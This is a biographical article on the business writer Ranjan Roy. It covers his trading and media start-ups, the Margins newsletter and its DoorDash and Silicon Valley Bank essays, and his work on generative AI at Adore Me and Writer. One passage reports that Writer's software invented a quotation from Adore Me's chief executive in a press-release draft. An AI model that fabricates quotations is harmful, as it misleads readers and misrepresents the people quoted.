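# Ranjan Roy: Career, the Margins Newsletter and the Big Technology Podcast

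## Trading, the Financial Times and media start-ups, to 2019

Ranjan Roy is an American business writer and commentator who started out as an emerging-markets trader in New York. He writes Margins, a newsletter on the business of technology, with Can Duruk, a former Uber software engineer. He also discusses the week's technology news with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz on the Friday edition of Big Technology Podcast. His best-known essay, about a friend's pizza restaurants and the delivery company DoorDash, reached a wider public through articles such as The Takeout's *How One Restaurant Scammed DoorDash And Made A Tidy Profit*. Alongside his writing, he has worked at the lingerie retailer Adore Me and, since April 2025, at Writer, which sells generative AI to companies.

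In the pizza essay, Roy called himself a "combination trader and startup person", which fits his career before 2019. He worked at a bank, then on a newspaper's experimental website, and then at two small media companies of his own.

### From Emory to the trading floor

Roy has a bachelor's degree in economics and political science from Emory University in Atlanta, according to The Org's career profile *Ranjan Roy*. In an early 2020 Margins essay, he recalled studying abroad in Rome in 2000, so he probably attended Emory around then.

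The earliest job listed in Roy's biographies is vice president, a common mid-level title at large banks, on Bank of America's emerging-markets trading desk in New York. The account written closest to that time is eMinutes' *Ranjan Roy* (2013), a few lines from a firm that had set up a Delaware corporation for him. It adds that he focused on Asian markets "in a 24 hour cycle", presumably because those markets trade mostly while New York is asleep.

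Emerging markets are countries such as India, Indonesia or Brazil, whose growing economies attract foreign investors but whose financial markets are smaller and riskier than those of the United States or Japan. A bank's trader in these markets quotes clients a buying price and a slightly higher selling price, and makes money on the difference. Suppose a trader offers to buy dollars at 45.00 Indian rupees each and sell them at 45.10. If one client sells the bank 10 million dollars and another buys the same amount a minute later, the bank keeps a million rupees, or roughly 22,000 dollars. If the second client takes an hour to appear, the bank holds the 10 million dollars until then, and a move in the rupee can cost it several times that profit. Much of the trader's skill is in deciding how much of that risk to keep and how much to pass on to other banks.

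Roy has described himself as a currency trader, though he has said little about what he traded. FX Markets' *BoA build-up complete* describes what the bank's European desk, a different team from his, offered: spot trades (currency exchanged at today's rate), forwards (a rate fixed now for a later date) and options (the right, without the obligation, to trade at a set rate). Alain Delelis, who ran currency trading there, said emerging-market currencies earned margins as high as European currencies had before the euro.

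Traders also look for arbitrage, the chance to buy something and immediately sell it for more elsewhere. Currency desks look for price differences between banks and between cities, which are usually tiny and disappear fast. Roy was still thinking about the idea long after he left the bank. His *Doordash and Societal Arbitrage* uses the example of a $24 pizza that DoorDash was selling for $16.

Roy was still trading when the 2008 financial crisis came. In March 2023, just after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, he wrote in *SVB and the Wealth Creation Flywheel* that the one thing he took from sitting on a trading floor in 2008 was that "this stuff does not happen everything, everywhere, all at once". He meant that a crisis unfolds in stages, and he expected the bank's failure to be one of several. In the same essay he admitted that he had at first feared depositors would lose access for months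 to anything above $250,000. He calmed down after looking up IndyMac and Washington Mutual, two lenders that failed in 2008, and reminding himself that regulators had wound them down in an orderly way.

The crisis also brought in near-zero interest rates, the policy Roy has written about most, which he shortens to ZIRP. Central banks commonly used this policy after 2008 and again in 2020 and 2021. It made borrowing cheap and pushed investors towards riskier assets. In the 2020 essay, Roy attributed his view of it to having been "an economics major or a currency trader". He pictures money as a simple organism that always swims towards yield, the return an investment pays. When he was writing, a three-month US Treasury bill, one of the safest investments, paid only 0.71%, so money went elsewhere.

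Roy left the bank to take an MBA at INSEAD, and lived in both France and Singapore, where the business school has campuses. Duruk also has an INSEAD MBA. No biography gives a date for Roy's move. He spent a few months of summer 2009 taking Mandarin classes in Beijing and was working in New York again by 2011, so he most likely left trading in 2008 or 2009 and finished the degree by 2010 or early 2011.

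### FT Tilt

He came back for a job at the *Financial Times*, as a director hired "to help launch and run FT Tilt", according to eMinutes. Tilt was a website that covered only emerging markets, with news and analysis for fund managers and other professionals. The newspaper ran it from New York, separately from the London newsroom, and described it as a start-up.

Sources differ on his title. The Org lists him as "Business Director", while Duruk and Roy's Margins website has "business manager". The 2013 wording deserves the most trust because it is closest to the events, but the later versions are useful because they place him on the commercial side of the project. He did not lead it. When news of the plan came out in October 2010, *FT's Tilt to cover emerging markets* (Roush, 2010) named three leaders. Paul Murphy, who had founded the newspaper's markets blog FT Alphaville, was editor-in-chief,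 Stacy-Marie Ishmael was editor and Tom Brammar was managing director. Tilt launched with a staff of twelve, ten of them editorial, which leaves about two on the business side. If Roy was there from the first day, he and Brammar may have been the whole business team.

Murphy justified the site by arguing that professional investors wanted companies in fast-growing countries covered as closely as western ones, and that newspapers had cut too many foreign correspondents to do it. He complained in Talking Biz News' *How FT Tilt will cover emerging markets* that a $20 billion deal in India or Dubai "ends up on page 136". Tilt therefore put reporters in the regions themselves. Sharp's *FT launches paid-for emerging markets site* described editorial staff in bureaus from Latin America and Africa to Russia and much of Asia. They wrote short, blog-like posts on narrow subjects. The Next Web's *The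 FT's Tilt takes a tech blog-style approach to financial news* (2011) gave the Dubai property market and the Jakarta stock index as examples.

The site opened on 10 January 2011 with two tiers. Subscribers to Tilt Pro paid for the news and analysis. Tilt Populi was free, but applicants had to show a real interest in emerging markets. Its members could post their own commentary and research. According to *FT launches new emerging markets news and analysis service Tilt*, readers in either tier could combine several tags to narrow the stream of stories, save that search to a "Tilt Bar" and get alerts by email or RSS feed.

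A couple of months before Tilt ended, it added another feature, Tempo, in which its journalists scored each story as upbeat or downbeat for the companies, sectors or types of asset involved. This is close to what traders want from the news, since they need to judge which way a price will move.

The *Financial Times* closed Tilt on 13 October 2011, nine months after launching it. Felix Salmon, then a finance blogger at Reuters, had seen problems with it on the first day. He complained that Tilt had one person for all of Latin America and was charging experts a high price to learn something they did not already know (Roush, *Why is FT's Tilt behind a paywall?*, 2011). He thought the newspaper should have given this coverage to all its readers. He later defended Tilt's journalism and blamed the closure on greed for subscription revenue.

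William Owen, a founder of the design firm Made by Many, agreed that the price was very high, at four figures a year, but did not think it explained everything. In Made by Many's *FT Tilt lists and sinks*, he described a product that was hard to understand, with obscure names for its service levels and a 960-word guide to using it. He used a free account on and off for nine months before the site began to make sense to him, and by then it was about to shut. This seems the better explanation, although neither he nor Salmon had subscriber numbers, and Owen called part of his own account speculation. The demand may well have been real. The newspaper tried again in April 2015 with EM Squared, which Roush's *FT launches new emerging markets news service* (2015) compared to Tilt.

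### Informerly

By May 2013 Roy had co-founded Informerly, a start-up that emailed people business news chosen for them. eMinutes reported his belief that there was "much work to be done in connecting global business news", a view that would also have fitted Tilt's launch. Tilt employed reporters and left readers to build their own filters, whereas Informerly selected articles published elsewhere and tried to work out what each reader needed with very little effort from them.

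One of the company's makers explained how in a discussion on Product Hunt, a site where people post and comment on new products. The reply is unsigned and may or may not be Roy's. Another user in the thread called Roy "a very thoughtful founder in this space".

The company covered only online shopping and retail at first, then slowly added media and advertising, financial services, and general technology and start-ups. It started narrow because it believed that a service has to understand both the articles and the people in a field before it can match them, and that rivals who tried to sort the whole internet for everybody had taken on too much.

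Recommendation services have no reading history for new users, so Informerly used their email addresses to estimate their interests. When somebody signed up, it used a service called FullContact to match the address against public profiles, mainly on LinkedIn, and tried to find the person's job title, employer and location. From these it built an initial "interest string", a profile of likely interests. New users could also fill in a form, and their answers took priority. One subscriber in the thread had asked for restaurants, online travel and email, and was getting a weekly selection on those topics.

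The makers expected the work per reader to shrink "towards zero or full automation" as the list grew. Profiling the first marketing manager at Amazon would take some thought, but they could reuse most of that profile for the next reader with a similar job.

The scheme is sensible, but a job title is only a rough guide to what somebody wants to read, and it is no guide when the public profile is missing or out of date. The form was the only remedy offered. The makers described the result as "we hope, good" but gave no figures for how often people opened the emails or clicked on the articles. Another user asked how the company planned to make money, and the reply did not answer the question. Product Hunt opened in late 2013, so Informerly lasted at least until then. It is unclear when and how Informerly ended.

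### The Edge Group and CUNY

Roy was founder and chief executive of his next company, The Edge Group, which sold similar skills to businesses. It produced newsletters and advised on them for consulting firms, think tanks, financial companies and corporate marketing departments. These organisations publish a lot of writing by their own experts, often in a form that few people read to the end.

Some of the newsletters were for a client's own staff. One consulting firm commissioned nine projects, on subjects from blockchain and the ethics of technology to the risks facing the consulting industry. Other newsletters were for marketing. For a client with a series of events, the company built two media brands and grew their mailing lists from nothing to more than 5,000 names. On its sales page, the company also claimed "significantly above-average metrics" for them but gave no figures. For another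 client, it overhauled the sign-up process and branding of ten external newsletters.

Two of the services involved data work. For the hundredth edition of a client-branded blockchain newsletter, the company used natural-language processing, software that finds patterns in text, to analyze every past email and every article they linked to, and turned the results into a story. In one project for its other service, "Custom Analytics and Reporting", it combined a client's database of customers and prospects with email records, so that the client could see which of the people it most wanted to reach were reading the newsletter. This reversed the approach of the company's earlier product, Informerly, which had used facts about readers to choose articles.

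Roy ran Informerly rather than working as its analyst. The team page listed nine other people, including a data analyst, Konstantin Antonov, and two content analysts. Roy's entry included the phrase "a lifelong quest to build the perfect personal reading system". The company also gave workshops, including one in which a group went from an idea to a sent newsletter in 90 minutes and another on the state of AI and language processing in marketing.

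The Edge Group's start date is uncertain, and it overlapped with Roy's next job, at Adore Me. According to The Org, he joined Adore Me in September 2018, but the biography that he and Duruk wrote for Margins, which they started in 2019, still described him as running "his own newsletter management company" in New York.

He has also taught part-time as an adjunct assistant professor at the City University of New York's Craig Newmark Graduate School of Journalism. Neither his subject nor his dates there are public, but his background would suit the school's teaching of "new technologies and storytelling tools", as the jobs site Idealist describes it.

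## The Margins newsletter, from 2019

Roy and Can Duruk started Margins in about March 2019, mainly to make each other write regularly. In their first-anniversary issue, they called it "a simple experiment". Duruk's first edition was about a memo by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. Roy's was about the Amazon Coat, a down jacket that had become an unlikely hit on the site.

Duruk is Turkish and moved to the United States for college, he said in Grover's interview *In conversation with Can Duruk, CTO of Felt*. After Carnegie Mellon University, he worked as an engineer at Digg, a forerunner of Reddit, and at the file-storage start-up Upthere. He joined Uber in 2014 and worked mostly on its sign-up and login systems. The Org's *Can Duruk* lists his departure as 2019, but his own CV, *Can Duruk*, lists it as 2017, which fits better with the MBA he began at INSEAD in 2018. He was a product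 manager at Very Good Security, a data-protection company, during the newsletter's early years, and then co-founded Felt, which makes software for drawing and sharing maps.

Roy graduated from INSEAD in 2010, according to BusinessBecause's *Forex Trader Quits Wall Street To Found Dotcom Start-up* (2012). Duruk finished at Carnegie Mellon the same year, so the two were not at INSEAD together. How they met is unclear.

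Roy and Duruk took turns writing the essays, usually opening with "Ranjan here" or "Can here". They presented the newsletter as a combination of finance and technology, though neither wrote only about his own field. Roy, for example, wrote one of the later issues about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant.

After a year they had 4,000 subscribers, a small readership that included some influential people. *The New York Times* had cited them, as had Matt Levine, who writes the finance newsletter Money Stuff, and FT Alphaville, the blog founded by Roy's old editor-in-chief at Tilt. For the second year they planned to send link recommendations on Tuesdays and essays on Fridays. In the anniversary issue, Roy discussed a misleading poll his friends had been sharing, which supposedly showed that 38% of Americans were refusing to drink Corona beer because of the coronavirus. He advised readers that if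 a news story made them want to share it, they probably shouldn't. A story he published less than three months later was one that thousands of people wanted to share.

### The pizza trade

"Doordash and Pizza Arbitrage" went out on Sunday 17 May 2020, but the events it describes began in March 2019, around the time Margins started. A friend of Roy's who owned a few pizza restaurants had decided against offering delivery because he wanted to concentrate on people eating in and did not want to compete with Domino's. Then customers started calling to complain about their deliveries. Roy kept his friend anonymous, but Now I Know's *Profit That’s Easy as Pie* identifies the restaurant as AJ's NY Pizzeria in Manhattan, Kansas.

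The owner found that DoorDash had added a delivery option to his Google listing without asking him. Roy explained it as a trial that the company ran on restaurants that had not signed up. DoorDash used software to copy the menu from the restaurant's website and took orders without charging anyone a fee. It could then show the owner how many orders it had brought in and propose a paid contract. Its call centre phoned in each order, and a driver paid at the counter with a card. The restaurant got its full price and had no easy way to tell DoorDash from any other customer. It also got bad reviews when pizzas arrived cold because the drivers did not have insulated bags.

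DoorDash also had the prices wrong, listing a $24 speciality pizza at $16. In a passage that Gruber (2020) quoted on the technology blog Daring Fireball, Roy first wondered whether the company was discounting on purpose to win customers. He then worked out that the software had probably picked up the price of a plain cheese pizza. Finally, he thought of arbitrage, in which the owner could buy his own pizzas for $16 each and have DoorDash pay him $24 for them.

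The owner doubted that it would work, so they tried it with ten pizzas, sent to a friend's house. He paid DoorDash $160 on his personal card, and the driver paid the restaurant $240, which put him $80 ahead before costs. Ingredients and other expenses took about $70 of that, leaving $10, or a dollar a pizza, according to Gizmodo's *DoorDash ‘Pizza Arbitrage’ Shows the FUBAR Economics of Delivery Apps*. Selling the pizzas to real customers at full price would have left $170 after the same costs.

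Because the owner was also the customer, he could fill the boxes with plain dough for another order, which made more money than sending real pizzas. Zona-M's *The incredible stupidity of capitalism* (2022) quotes Roy's calculation that $240, minus $160 for the order and $5 for the boxes, leaves $75. He counted the dough as free. Gizmodo pointed out that the figures leave out any tip for the driver. A 15% tip on $160 is $24, which would cut the $75 to $51 and turn the $10 profit on real pizzas into a $14 loss.

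Even so, this is close to a textbook arbitrage, and it had one advantage over currency trading, where traders' own buying and selling soon closes a price gap. The pizza gap stayed open because the $16 price came from a software error and nobody at DoorDash seems to have been checking. Roy and his friend repeated the trade several times over a few weeks, partly to see whether the company would notice, but it didn't.

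Roy saw the trade as typical of the start-ups of the 2010s. He called them "WeWorkian", after the office-rental company whose attempt to list its shares collapsed in 2019. They raised and lost a lot of money and wrecked the economics of an industry. DoorDash had lost $450 million in 2019 on revenue of $900 million. Grubhub, a rival that used to make a profit, lost $33 million in the first quarter of 2020. Investors were covering part of the cost of each customer's dinner, and couriers' low pay was keeping the rest down. Uber was in talks to buy Grubhub that month. Roy could see the business paying off only if a few survivors gained a monopoly and raised prices, and he doubted that even this would work.

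The pizza trade is weaker evidence for that argument than the companies' accounts. DoorDash might sensibly lose $80 on a trial that brings in a new restaurant, and a misread menu shows only that its software was unreliable. The annual losses are more serious, although many young companies lose money while they grow. But a man selling boxes of dough to himself is easier for readers to picture than a loss of $450 million.

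Within hours, members of the discussion site MetaFilter were arguing about the essay in *We both agreed, fuck Doordash* (2020), a thread named after Roy and his friend's verdict on the company. The Verge covered it the next day in an article by Bijan Stephen, reposted as IPS News' *A pizzeria owner made money buying his own $24 pizzas from DoorDash*. Stephen agreed with Roy that investors' money meant these companies did not have to make a profit. Gruber called the story a perfect example of "counterfeit capitalism". Roy later discussed delivery apps in the Slate podcast episode *Your Delivery Habit Isn't Helping*, and programmers on the forum Hacker News were still sharing the essay in January 2026. In an unsupported comment there, one anonymous user claimed to have done something similar with a local Italian restaurant, placing a $5,000 order for a homeless shelter for which DoorDash supposedly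 paid over $20,000.

DoorDash declined to comment to the BBC, according to Now I Know, and did not respond to Fox News. It did defend listing restaurants without permission in its answers to other owners. In Fox Business' *DoorDash, Grubhub skewered by small restaurants for posting menus without permission*, a spokesperson cited research that more than 80% of sales through such platforms came from new customers who would not otherwise have eaten in. This does not address the objection of an owner who does not want delivery. During the pandemic another spokesperson, Cat McCormack, told a Phoenix reporter that the company had recently stopped the practice (Trimble, in *Didn’t Sign Up for DoorDash?*). The official statement McCormack supplied was vaguer. According to it, DoorDash still "occasionally" acted as a courier for restaurants without a contract and removed those that asked.

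### DoorDash's S-1

Roy was a recognised critic of DoorDash by the time the company filed its S-1 in November 2020. Mario Gabriele, who ran the newsletter The Generalist, recruited him to analyse the filing with a group that included a former manager of DoorDash's New York operations. In Danco's interview *The next evolution of the Internet Newsletter*, Gabriele called the pizza essay "unbelievable".

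Roy had not planned to write about DoorDash again in Margins, but he changed his mind after reading that an auditor had found a "material weakness" in the company's internal financial controls. To him, this sounded like a formal description of the $16 pizza episode. In *Doordash and Societal Arbitrage*, Roy argued that he and his friend had exploited one wrong price, while DoorDash was exploiting gaps in the law on a far larger scale.

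He began with the audit rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 makes managers responsible for the controls that catch errors and theft, and requires an outside auditor to vouch for those controls. Compliance is expensive, and it weighs more heavily on small companies because the cost does not rise in step with revenue. In 2012 Congress therefore excused "emerging growth companies" from some of the audit requirements, hoping that more small businesses would sell shares to the public. DoorDash claimed the exemption when it had $1.9 billion of revenue in nine months and a rumoured value of $25 billion.

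Roy noticed that the limit was $1.07 billion of annual revenue and could not see how DoorDash qualified. It probably did because the test is based on the last complete financial year, and in 2019 the company took in only about $900 million. DoorDash would lose the status at the end of 2020, so the exemption was worth less to it than Roy implied. His general complaint about the rule is stronger, because Peloton, Palantir and Twitter had all used an exemption that Congress meant for small businesses.

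Roy's more important argument was that DoorDash could not survive without treating its couriers as independent contractors, which means it does not pay for their health insurance or the payroll taxes it would owe on employees. The company had put $48 million into a campaign to keep this arrangement, and Californians had just voted for Proposition 22, which let delivery apps go on using contractors. Roy also argued that customers would not pay the true price of a delivery, so investors had to subsidise it until people got used to the service.

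Roy blamed lawmakers and the public more than DoorDash. He quoted Uber's co-founder, Travis Kalanick, saying in 2013 that "we are legal", and wrote that DoorDash too had stayed within the rules. That is doubtful for one of his examples, misleading customers about tips. The District of Columbia's attorney general had sued over the practice in 2019, alleging that DoorDash let customers think their tips went to couriers while in effect keeping the money as extra profit. In 2020 the company agreed to pay $2.5 million and ensure that tips reached workers without lowering their base pay, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Luján (2023).

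The most quotable part of the essay is also the least reliable. Dashers were not getting shares in the listing, but DoorDash had promised them around $12 million in cash bonuses. Roy divided this by the 1.9 million people who had signed up as Dashers since mid-March and got $6.25 each, though the correct answer is about $6.32. He expected the real figure to be lower because he had left out everyone who joined earlier. He then compared the $6.25 with a gain of $6.25 billion for Tony Xu, the chief executive, a ratio of exactly a billion to one.

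The ratio came out so neatly because Roy had made up Xu's stake, as he admitted in the next paragraph. He had assumed that Xu owned 25% of a company worth $25 billion. The S-1 listed Xu's share of one class of stock, 41.6% of the shares with 20 votes each, but not his share of the whole company. Roy also mentioned an outside estimate of $2.3 billion for all three founders together, little more than a third of the sum he had invented for Xu alone. He would have done better to use that estimate, which would still have shown an enormous gap between founders and couriers.

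Although Roy criticized DoorDash, he would have bet on it. He thought that, if the rules stayed the same, it was the delivery company most likely to gain the power to raise prices while making sure its couriers never became employees. DoorDash had just reported a profit for the second quarter of 2020, $23 million according to the senator's letter, and had handled 543 million orders in nine months, three times as many as a year earlier. Roy attributed the profit to the pandemic, which left restaurants with no other way to sell and many people with no other work.

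Roy was right that DoorDash would win. It has 56% of the American food delivery market and joined the Fortune 500 in 2024, according to a copy of its Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki. It has also made a profit after more than a decade of losses, according to Money with Katie's *The venture capitalization of culture*, so his doubts in the pizza essay about whether the model could ever be profitable look too strong. He also seems to have overestimated the pandemic's effect, since sales on delivery platforms kept growing after lockdowns ended, by 6% in the year to August 2023.

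That last figure comes from an April 2024 letter from the Office of Senator Warren, which also bears on Roy's forecast about prices. The letter describes customers paying twice, first through menu prices that restaurants raise on the app to cover fees of up to 30%, and then through DoorDash's own charges. Delivery is clearly expensive, but this doesn't show how much of the cost DoorDash has added since 2020. The company also has competitors. MBI Deep Dives' *DoorDash* names Uber, along with Amazon, Walmart and Instacart in groceries. Roy also feared that hundreds of local restaurants would close and leave people with chains and delivery-only kitchens. This part is hard to judge because the pandemic was closing restaurants anyway.

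### Silicon Valley Bank

Roy returned to the question of who gains from cheap money in March 2023, in *SVB and the Wealth Creation Flywheel*. Silicon Valley Bank, which served start-ups and their investors, had failed a few days earlier, and Roy had discussed the collapse with Kantrowitz on the podcast that morning.

Money had poured into the bank while interest rates were near zero. Its deposits more than tripled between 2019 and the first quarter of 2022, while deposits across the industry grew by 37%. It could not lend out that much, so it bought long-term US government bonds and bonds backed by mortgages. These are safe for an owner who can wait to be repaid, but their market price falls when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more. Rates rose through 2022. Customers grew nervous about the bank's losses and withdrew $42 billion in one day. The government then protected all depositors,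 including those with more than the insured $250,000, but let shareholders lose their money.

Many of the bank's depositors had done very well out of its unusual lending, so Roy disagreed with the usual view that they were innocent bystanders to its poor risk management. The bank gave founders and venture capitalists personal mortgages at what he had heard were preferential rates, and these made up 14% of its loans. In late 2021, one start-up arranged to borrow $8 million from it at 4%, when the next best offer was 13%. Drawing the whole loan would have saved the company $720,000 a year in interest. More than half of the bank's $73.6 billion in loans went to investment funds, which could use the credit to buy into a company before collecting the cash from their own backers.

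The bank also invested in its customers. It put $234 million into Sequoia Capital funds and $173 million into Andreessen Horowitz funds, and it held rights to buy shares in 3,234 companies.

The flywheel in Roy's title is a cycle involving the bank, venture funds and start-ups. Credit from the bank let a venture fund invest faster, and the fund pressed its start-ups to keep their money at the bank. As the start-ups rose in value, founders and investors got richer and deposited more. Eventually the bank held more money than it could handle safely, and the people it had helped to enrich withdrew their money and told their companies to do the same.

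Roy quoted an opposing view from Matt Levine, the finance writer who had cited Margins in its first year. Levine argued that customers should be able to leave money in a bank without thinking about its safety, and that regulators have failed if large depositors have to study a bank's risks. He compared this to food safety rules, which nobody criticizes for discouraging shoppers from investigating their supermarket's suppliers. Roy replied that "not all deposits are created equal".

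Levine has the stronger argument. Roy gives good reasons to feel less sorry for the bank's customers, but a founder with a cheap mortgage was no better at judging a bond portfolio than anybody else. The benefits were also uneven, since the bank offered the mortgages by invitation, and a company that only kept its payroll money there may have got little out of the flywheel.

Roy is more convincing when he argues that the rescue was unnecessary. He wrote that regulators could have sold the bank's $120 billion of bonds within hours. Sheila Bair, who ran the US deposit insurer from 2006 to 2011, said that customers should normally have received a sizeable payment that week. Most companies could then have paid their staff, and depositors would have lost a little at worst. Roy could not understand why venture capitalists had spent the weekend predicting disaster. One of them, Brad Gerstner, had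 praised Meta's layoffs just before the panic, worried in public about start-up employees during it, and praised layoffs again the day after the rescue. Roy did not really address how large depositors at other banks would have reacted to even a small loss.

### After March 2023

That essay is the latest known issue of Margins. It is at the top of the list of 182 issues in Reletter's newsletter catalogue, *Margins by Ranjan Roy and Can Duruk*. The catalogue labels it "2 years ago", so the list dates from about 2025 and may miss newer issues. If 182 is the full count, Roy and Duruk averaged nearly an issue a week over four years, but they had slowed by the end. Duruk began one of the last four issues by apologising for "a long hiatus".

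Duruk and Roy do not seem to have announced an end to the newsletter. Its website still describes it as biweekly and Roy as running his own newsletter company, but that description is years out of date. Duruk had been building Felt since late 2020, and by 2023 Roy was discussing the news with Kantrowitz on the Friday edition of the Big Technology Podcast, so they probably had less time for the newsletter.

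## Retail strategy at Adore Me and AI software at Writer

For most of the time he was writing Margins, Roy also worked in retail at Adore Me. The company started in 2011 as an online lingerie shop and grew into a broader clothing brand with modest prices and a wide range of sizes. Customers could take out a monthly subscription or use Home Try-On to try clothes before deciding what to keep.

Profiles of Roy give different dates for when he joined. The Org lists September 2018, while an automated profile on Mesh, a contacts app, lists September 2019. Roy told Weaver (2025), in *Building with words*, that he started in "late 2018", so the earlier date is probably right. Podcast notes from 2020 still listed him as head of The Edge Group, his content agency. He may have kept it going on the side, or the notes may have used an old biography, like the one on the Margins website.

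Roy was vice president of strategy at Adore Me. In 2022 his speaker biography for Adweek mentioned marketing and expansion into new categories. By 2024 he was also working on sustainability and "satellite brands", according to Retail Innovation Conference & Expo's *Meet the #RICE24 Digital Marketing & Ecommerce Advisory Council*. Another of his projects, "Adore Me Everywhere", put the brand's products on other companies' online marketplaces. Articles still called him vice president in May 2024, so he was probably promoted to senior vice president in his last year there.

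### The sale to Victoria's Secret

Victoria's Secret agreed to buy Adore Me in November 2022 and completed the purchase two months later. It paid $400 million in cash up front and agreed to pay more later, partly a fixed sum and partly an amount that depended on Adore Me's results over two years, according to Victoria's Secret & Co. (2022). The later payments could range from $80 million to $300 million, for a total price of $480 million to $700 million.

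Martin Waters, then chief executive of Victoria's Secret, called buying Adore Me a "two for one opportunity" because the company would get a growing business with 1.2 million active customers as well as technology for its own websites (Victoria's Secret & Co., 2023). Adore Me had sales of about $250 million in 2022. Roy has said that revenue grew from $70 million to more than $300 million while he was there, so it must have passed $300 million after the sale. Weaver, writing on the blog of Roy's current employer, credits him with "helping engineer" this growth but does not separate his contribution from everyone else's.

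### Automating the boring writing

Roy had followed software that writes and summarises text since 2014 or 2015, when he was running Informerly, his news start-up. He did not think it was ready then, but he changed his mind after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could produce passable prose on request. He began looking for tools that Adore Me could use and chose Writer because it made software specifically for businesses.

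Adore Me first used Writer as a more advanced spelling and grammar checker. The software compared drafts with the company's style guide as people typed, which helped staff outside the copywriting team write in the brand's voice. A separate guide covered sustainability. It ruled out "green" and "eco-conscious", the latter because the head of compliance had objected that a fibre can't be conscious.

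The next step was to have the software write first drafts. In Writer's 2022 interview *Seeing is believing*, Roy explained that he chose tasks by asking how structured the writing was and how much it bored the person doing it. Having past examples for training the model also helped. Google search ads, press releases and product descriptions suited the software. Facebook ads were harder because the words usually refer to a picture. Roy also struggled to persuade colleagues to test the software on ads that brought in a lot of revenue.

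Writer built an application for press releases that turned about eight bullet points into a full draft. One draft included a made-up quotation from Adore Me's chief executive about how exciting a new partnership was, though nobody had given the software a quotation or asked for one. Roy remembers this as the moment that won him over, because the draft looked so much like a real press release. The invented quotation is also a good reason to check the drafts, since publicists who make up quotations normally get the executive's approval.

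By the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Adore Me had automated all its product descriptions. Copywriters controlled the prompts, the written instructions for the model. Later, Roy's team linked several tasks together so the software could turn one finished description into versions for Amazon, Walmart, Target and Macy's, which all have different requirements. Adding translation of product pages was then fairly quick.

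Roy estimated that the software cut the time for other kinds of writing by 20% to 50%, with people still checking and adjusting the text. He did not say how closely anyone read the product descriptions.

The reported time savings on those descriptions vary a lot. Writer advertises 35 hours saved per writer per month and "thousands of hours a year" overall. In the interview, Roy said Adore Me was saving 30 to 40 hours a month on work like product descriptions, which sounds like a total for the team. But Dominguez quotes him as saying "per writer" in *Adore Me Ramps Up Creative Projects By Leaning on AI Writing*.

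The lower figure is more plausible. Adore Me launched 993 products in 2021, or about 83 a month, so a total saving of 35 hours a month is about 25 minutes per description. To save 2,000 hours a year, Adore Me would have needed about five writers each saving 35 hours a month, or more than two hours per description, which is a long time to spend on one product. Weaver's article gives an even less likely figure of more than 40 hours per description, which is probably a garbled version of the monthly total.

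Roy claimed only that the software did not hurt sales. Adore Me tested the automated descriptions and found that its conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy something, stayed the same. He was satisfied with that because he was trying to save time. Writer reports that click-through on product descriptions rose by 23% over six months, but without a comparison group it is hard to know whether the new text caused the increase. Writer's *Retail and consumer goods* credits the software with helping Adore Me expand abroad and achieve "a 40% increase in search volume", which could mean that more people searched for the brand or that more visitors arrived from search engines.

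All these figures come from Writer, which sells the software, and Adore Me, which had chosen it. Dominguez's trade press article also relies on Roy's numbers. The conversion result is the easiest to believe because it is the least flattering to Writer, although neither company said how large the test was.

### AM by You

Roy's other large AI project let customers design their own underwear. He and his colleagues began experimenting with the image generators Midjourney and DALL-E in about 2022. They soon found that images were much harder to use in the business than text, especially pictures of models in lingerie. A small group from the technology, marketing and creative teams instead developed the idea of customer-designed underwear alongside their normal work, and Adore Me launched it in 2024 as AM by You.

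A shopper typed a description of the print she wanted, including any colours, patterns or images. The request went to a version of the image model Stable Diffusion XL that Adore Me had trained for fashion prints. The model starts with random noise and, guided by the words, refines it in steps into a picture. Image generators normally produce a single rectangular picture, and Roy did not want to "put a square of an image on a T-shirt". Adore Me's system therefore repeated the main part of the design and fitted it to the shape of a blank bralette and panty set. The company also had a moderation process for unsuitable requests.

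The shopper could change the wording and try again until she liked the result, then order the set for $54.95. The system then sent a high-resolution image to a printer at Adore Me's own facility. The printer, made by Adore Me's partner MAS, laid out the design on a plate and printed the garments one at a time. Because Adore Me printed each set only after it was ordered, the company did not have to guess which designs would sell or get rid of the ones that didn't.

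Adore Me tested the service for five months on some of its most loyal customers. According to Retail TouchPoints' *How Adore Me is Making Every Shopper a Lingerie Designer* (2024), up to 70% of them tried more than one prompt, and the average was 5.4 prompts per session. Roy noticed people adding words and moving them around as they learned what worked. They especially liked animals and messages of love, and he thought the requests could guide the company's ordinary designs too.

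By May 2024, users had entered more than 70,000 prompts, which would be about 13,000 sessions at the average number of prompts per session in the test. The average session lasted over four minutes, compared with an industry benchmark of 12 seconds. The comparison is generous because writing five prompts and waiting for five pictures takes time. Roy described AM by You as "just as much of an engagement tool as it is a product", but he did not say how many sets it had sold.

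Buying Adore Me turned out badly for Victoria's Secret. The company wrote down Adore Me assets by $120 million before tax in the 2025 financial year, according to Retail Dive. On 3 December 2026, it announced that it would close the brand and expected to finish by mid-2027, Howland (2026) reported in *Victoria's Secret & Co. will shut down Adore Me next year*. Only three of the company's 1,459 stores were Adore Me shops by then. EconoTimes' *Victoria's Secret to Wind Down Adore Me, Raises Fiscal 2026 Sales Outlook* (2026) cites estimates of $18 million to $28 million in closure costs for the fourth quarter and a one-off tax benefit of $115 million to $130 million.

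The closure is weak evidence of how well Roy's projects worked. He had left 20 months earlier, and saving a week of copywriting each month was too small a gain to decide the future of a business with $250 million in sales.

### From customer to supplier

In April 2025 Roy joined Writer, which May Habib and Waseem Alshikh founded in August 2020, as vice president and industry lead for retail. According to Contrary Research, which belongs to an investment firm, Writer sells businesses its own language models together with a system that finds relevant information in a client's documents and controls on what the software can produce. Employees can build applications with the software even if they can't program.

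Writer also offers retailers ready-made agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps. Some write product pages or adapt them for other countries. Clients can combine agents for larger jobs, such as tracking competitors' prices or coordinating a product launch.

Roy helps large retailers use this software, drawing on what he learned at Adore Me. He advises them to "crawl, walk, run" by starting with a simple problem that has measurable results, as he did with product descriptions, then moving on to related tasks, and only later trying things that were impossible before.

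Most of the retailers he spoke to had already tried generative AI and failed. Weaver's article attributes this to how they organised the work, particularly when IT departments kept control of the software, and Roy argues that letting a copywriter write the prompts "changes the entire thing". That explanation fits his experience at Adore Me, but it also suits Writer, whose product is meant for people who can't program. The article's supporting statistics come from Writer's own survey, in which 72% of executives said their company developed AI applications in isolation.

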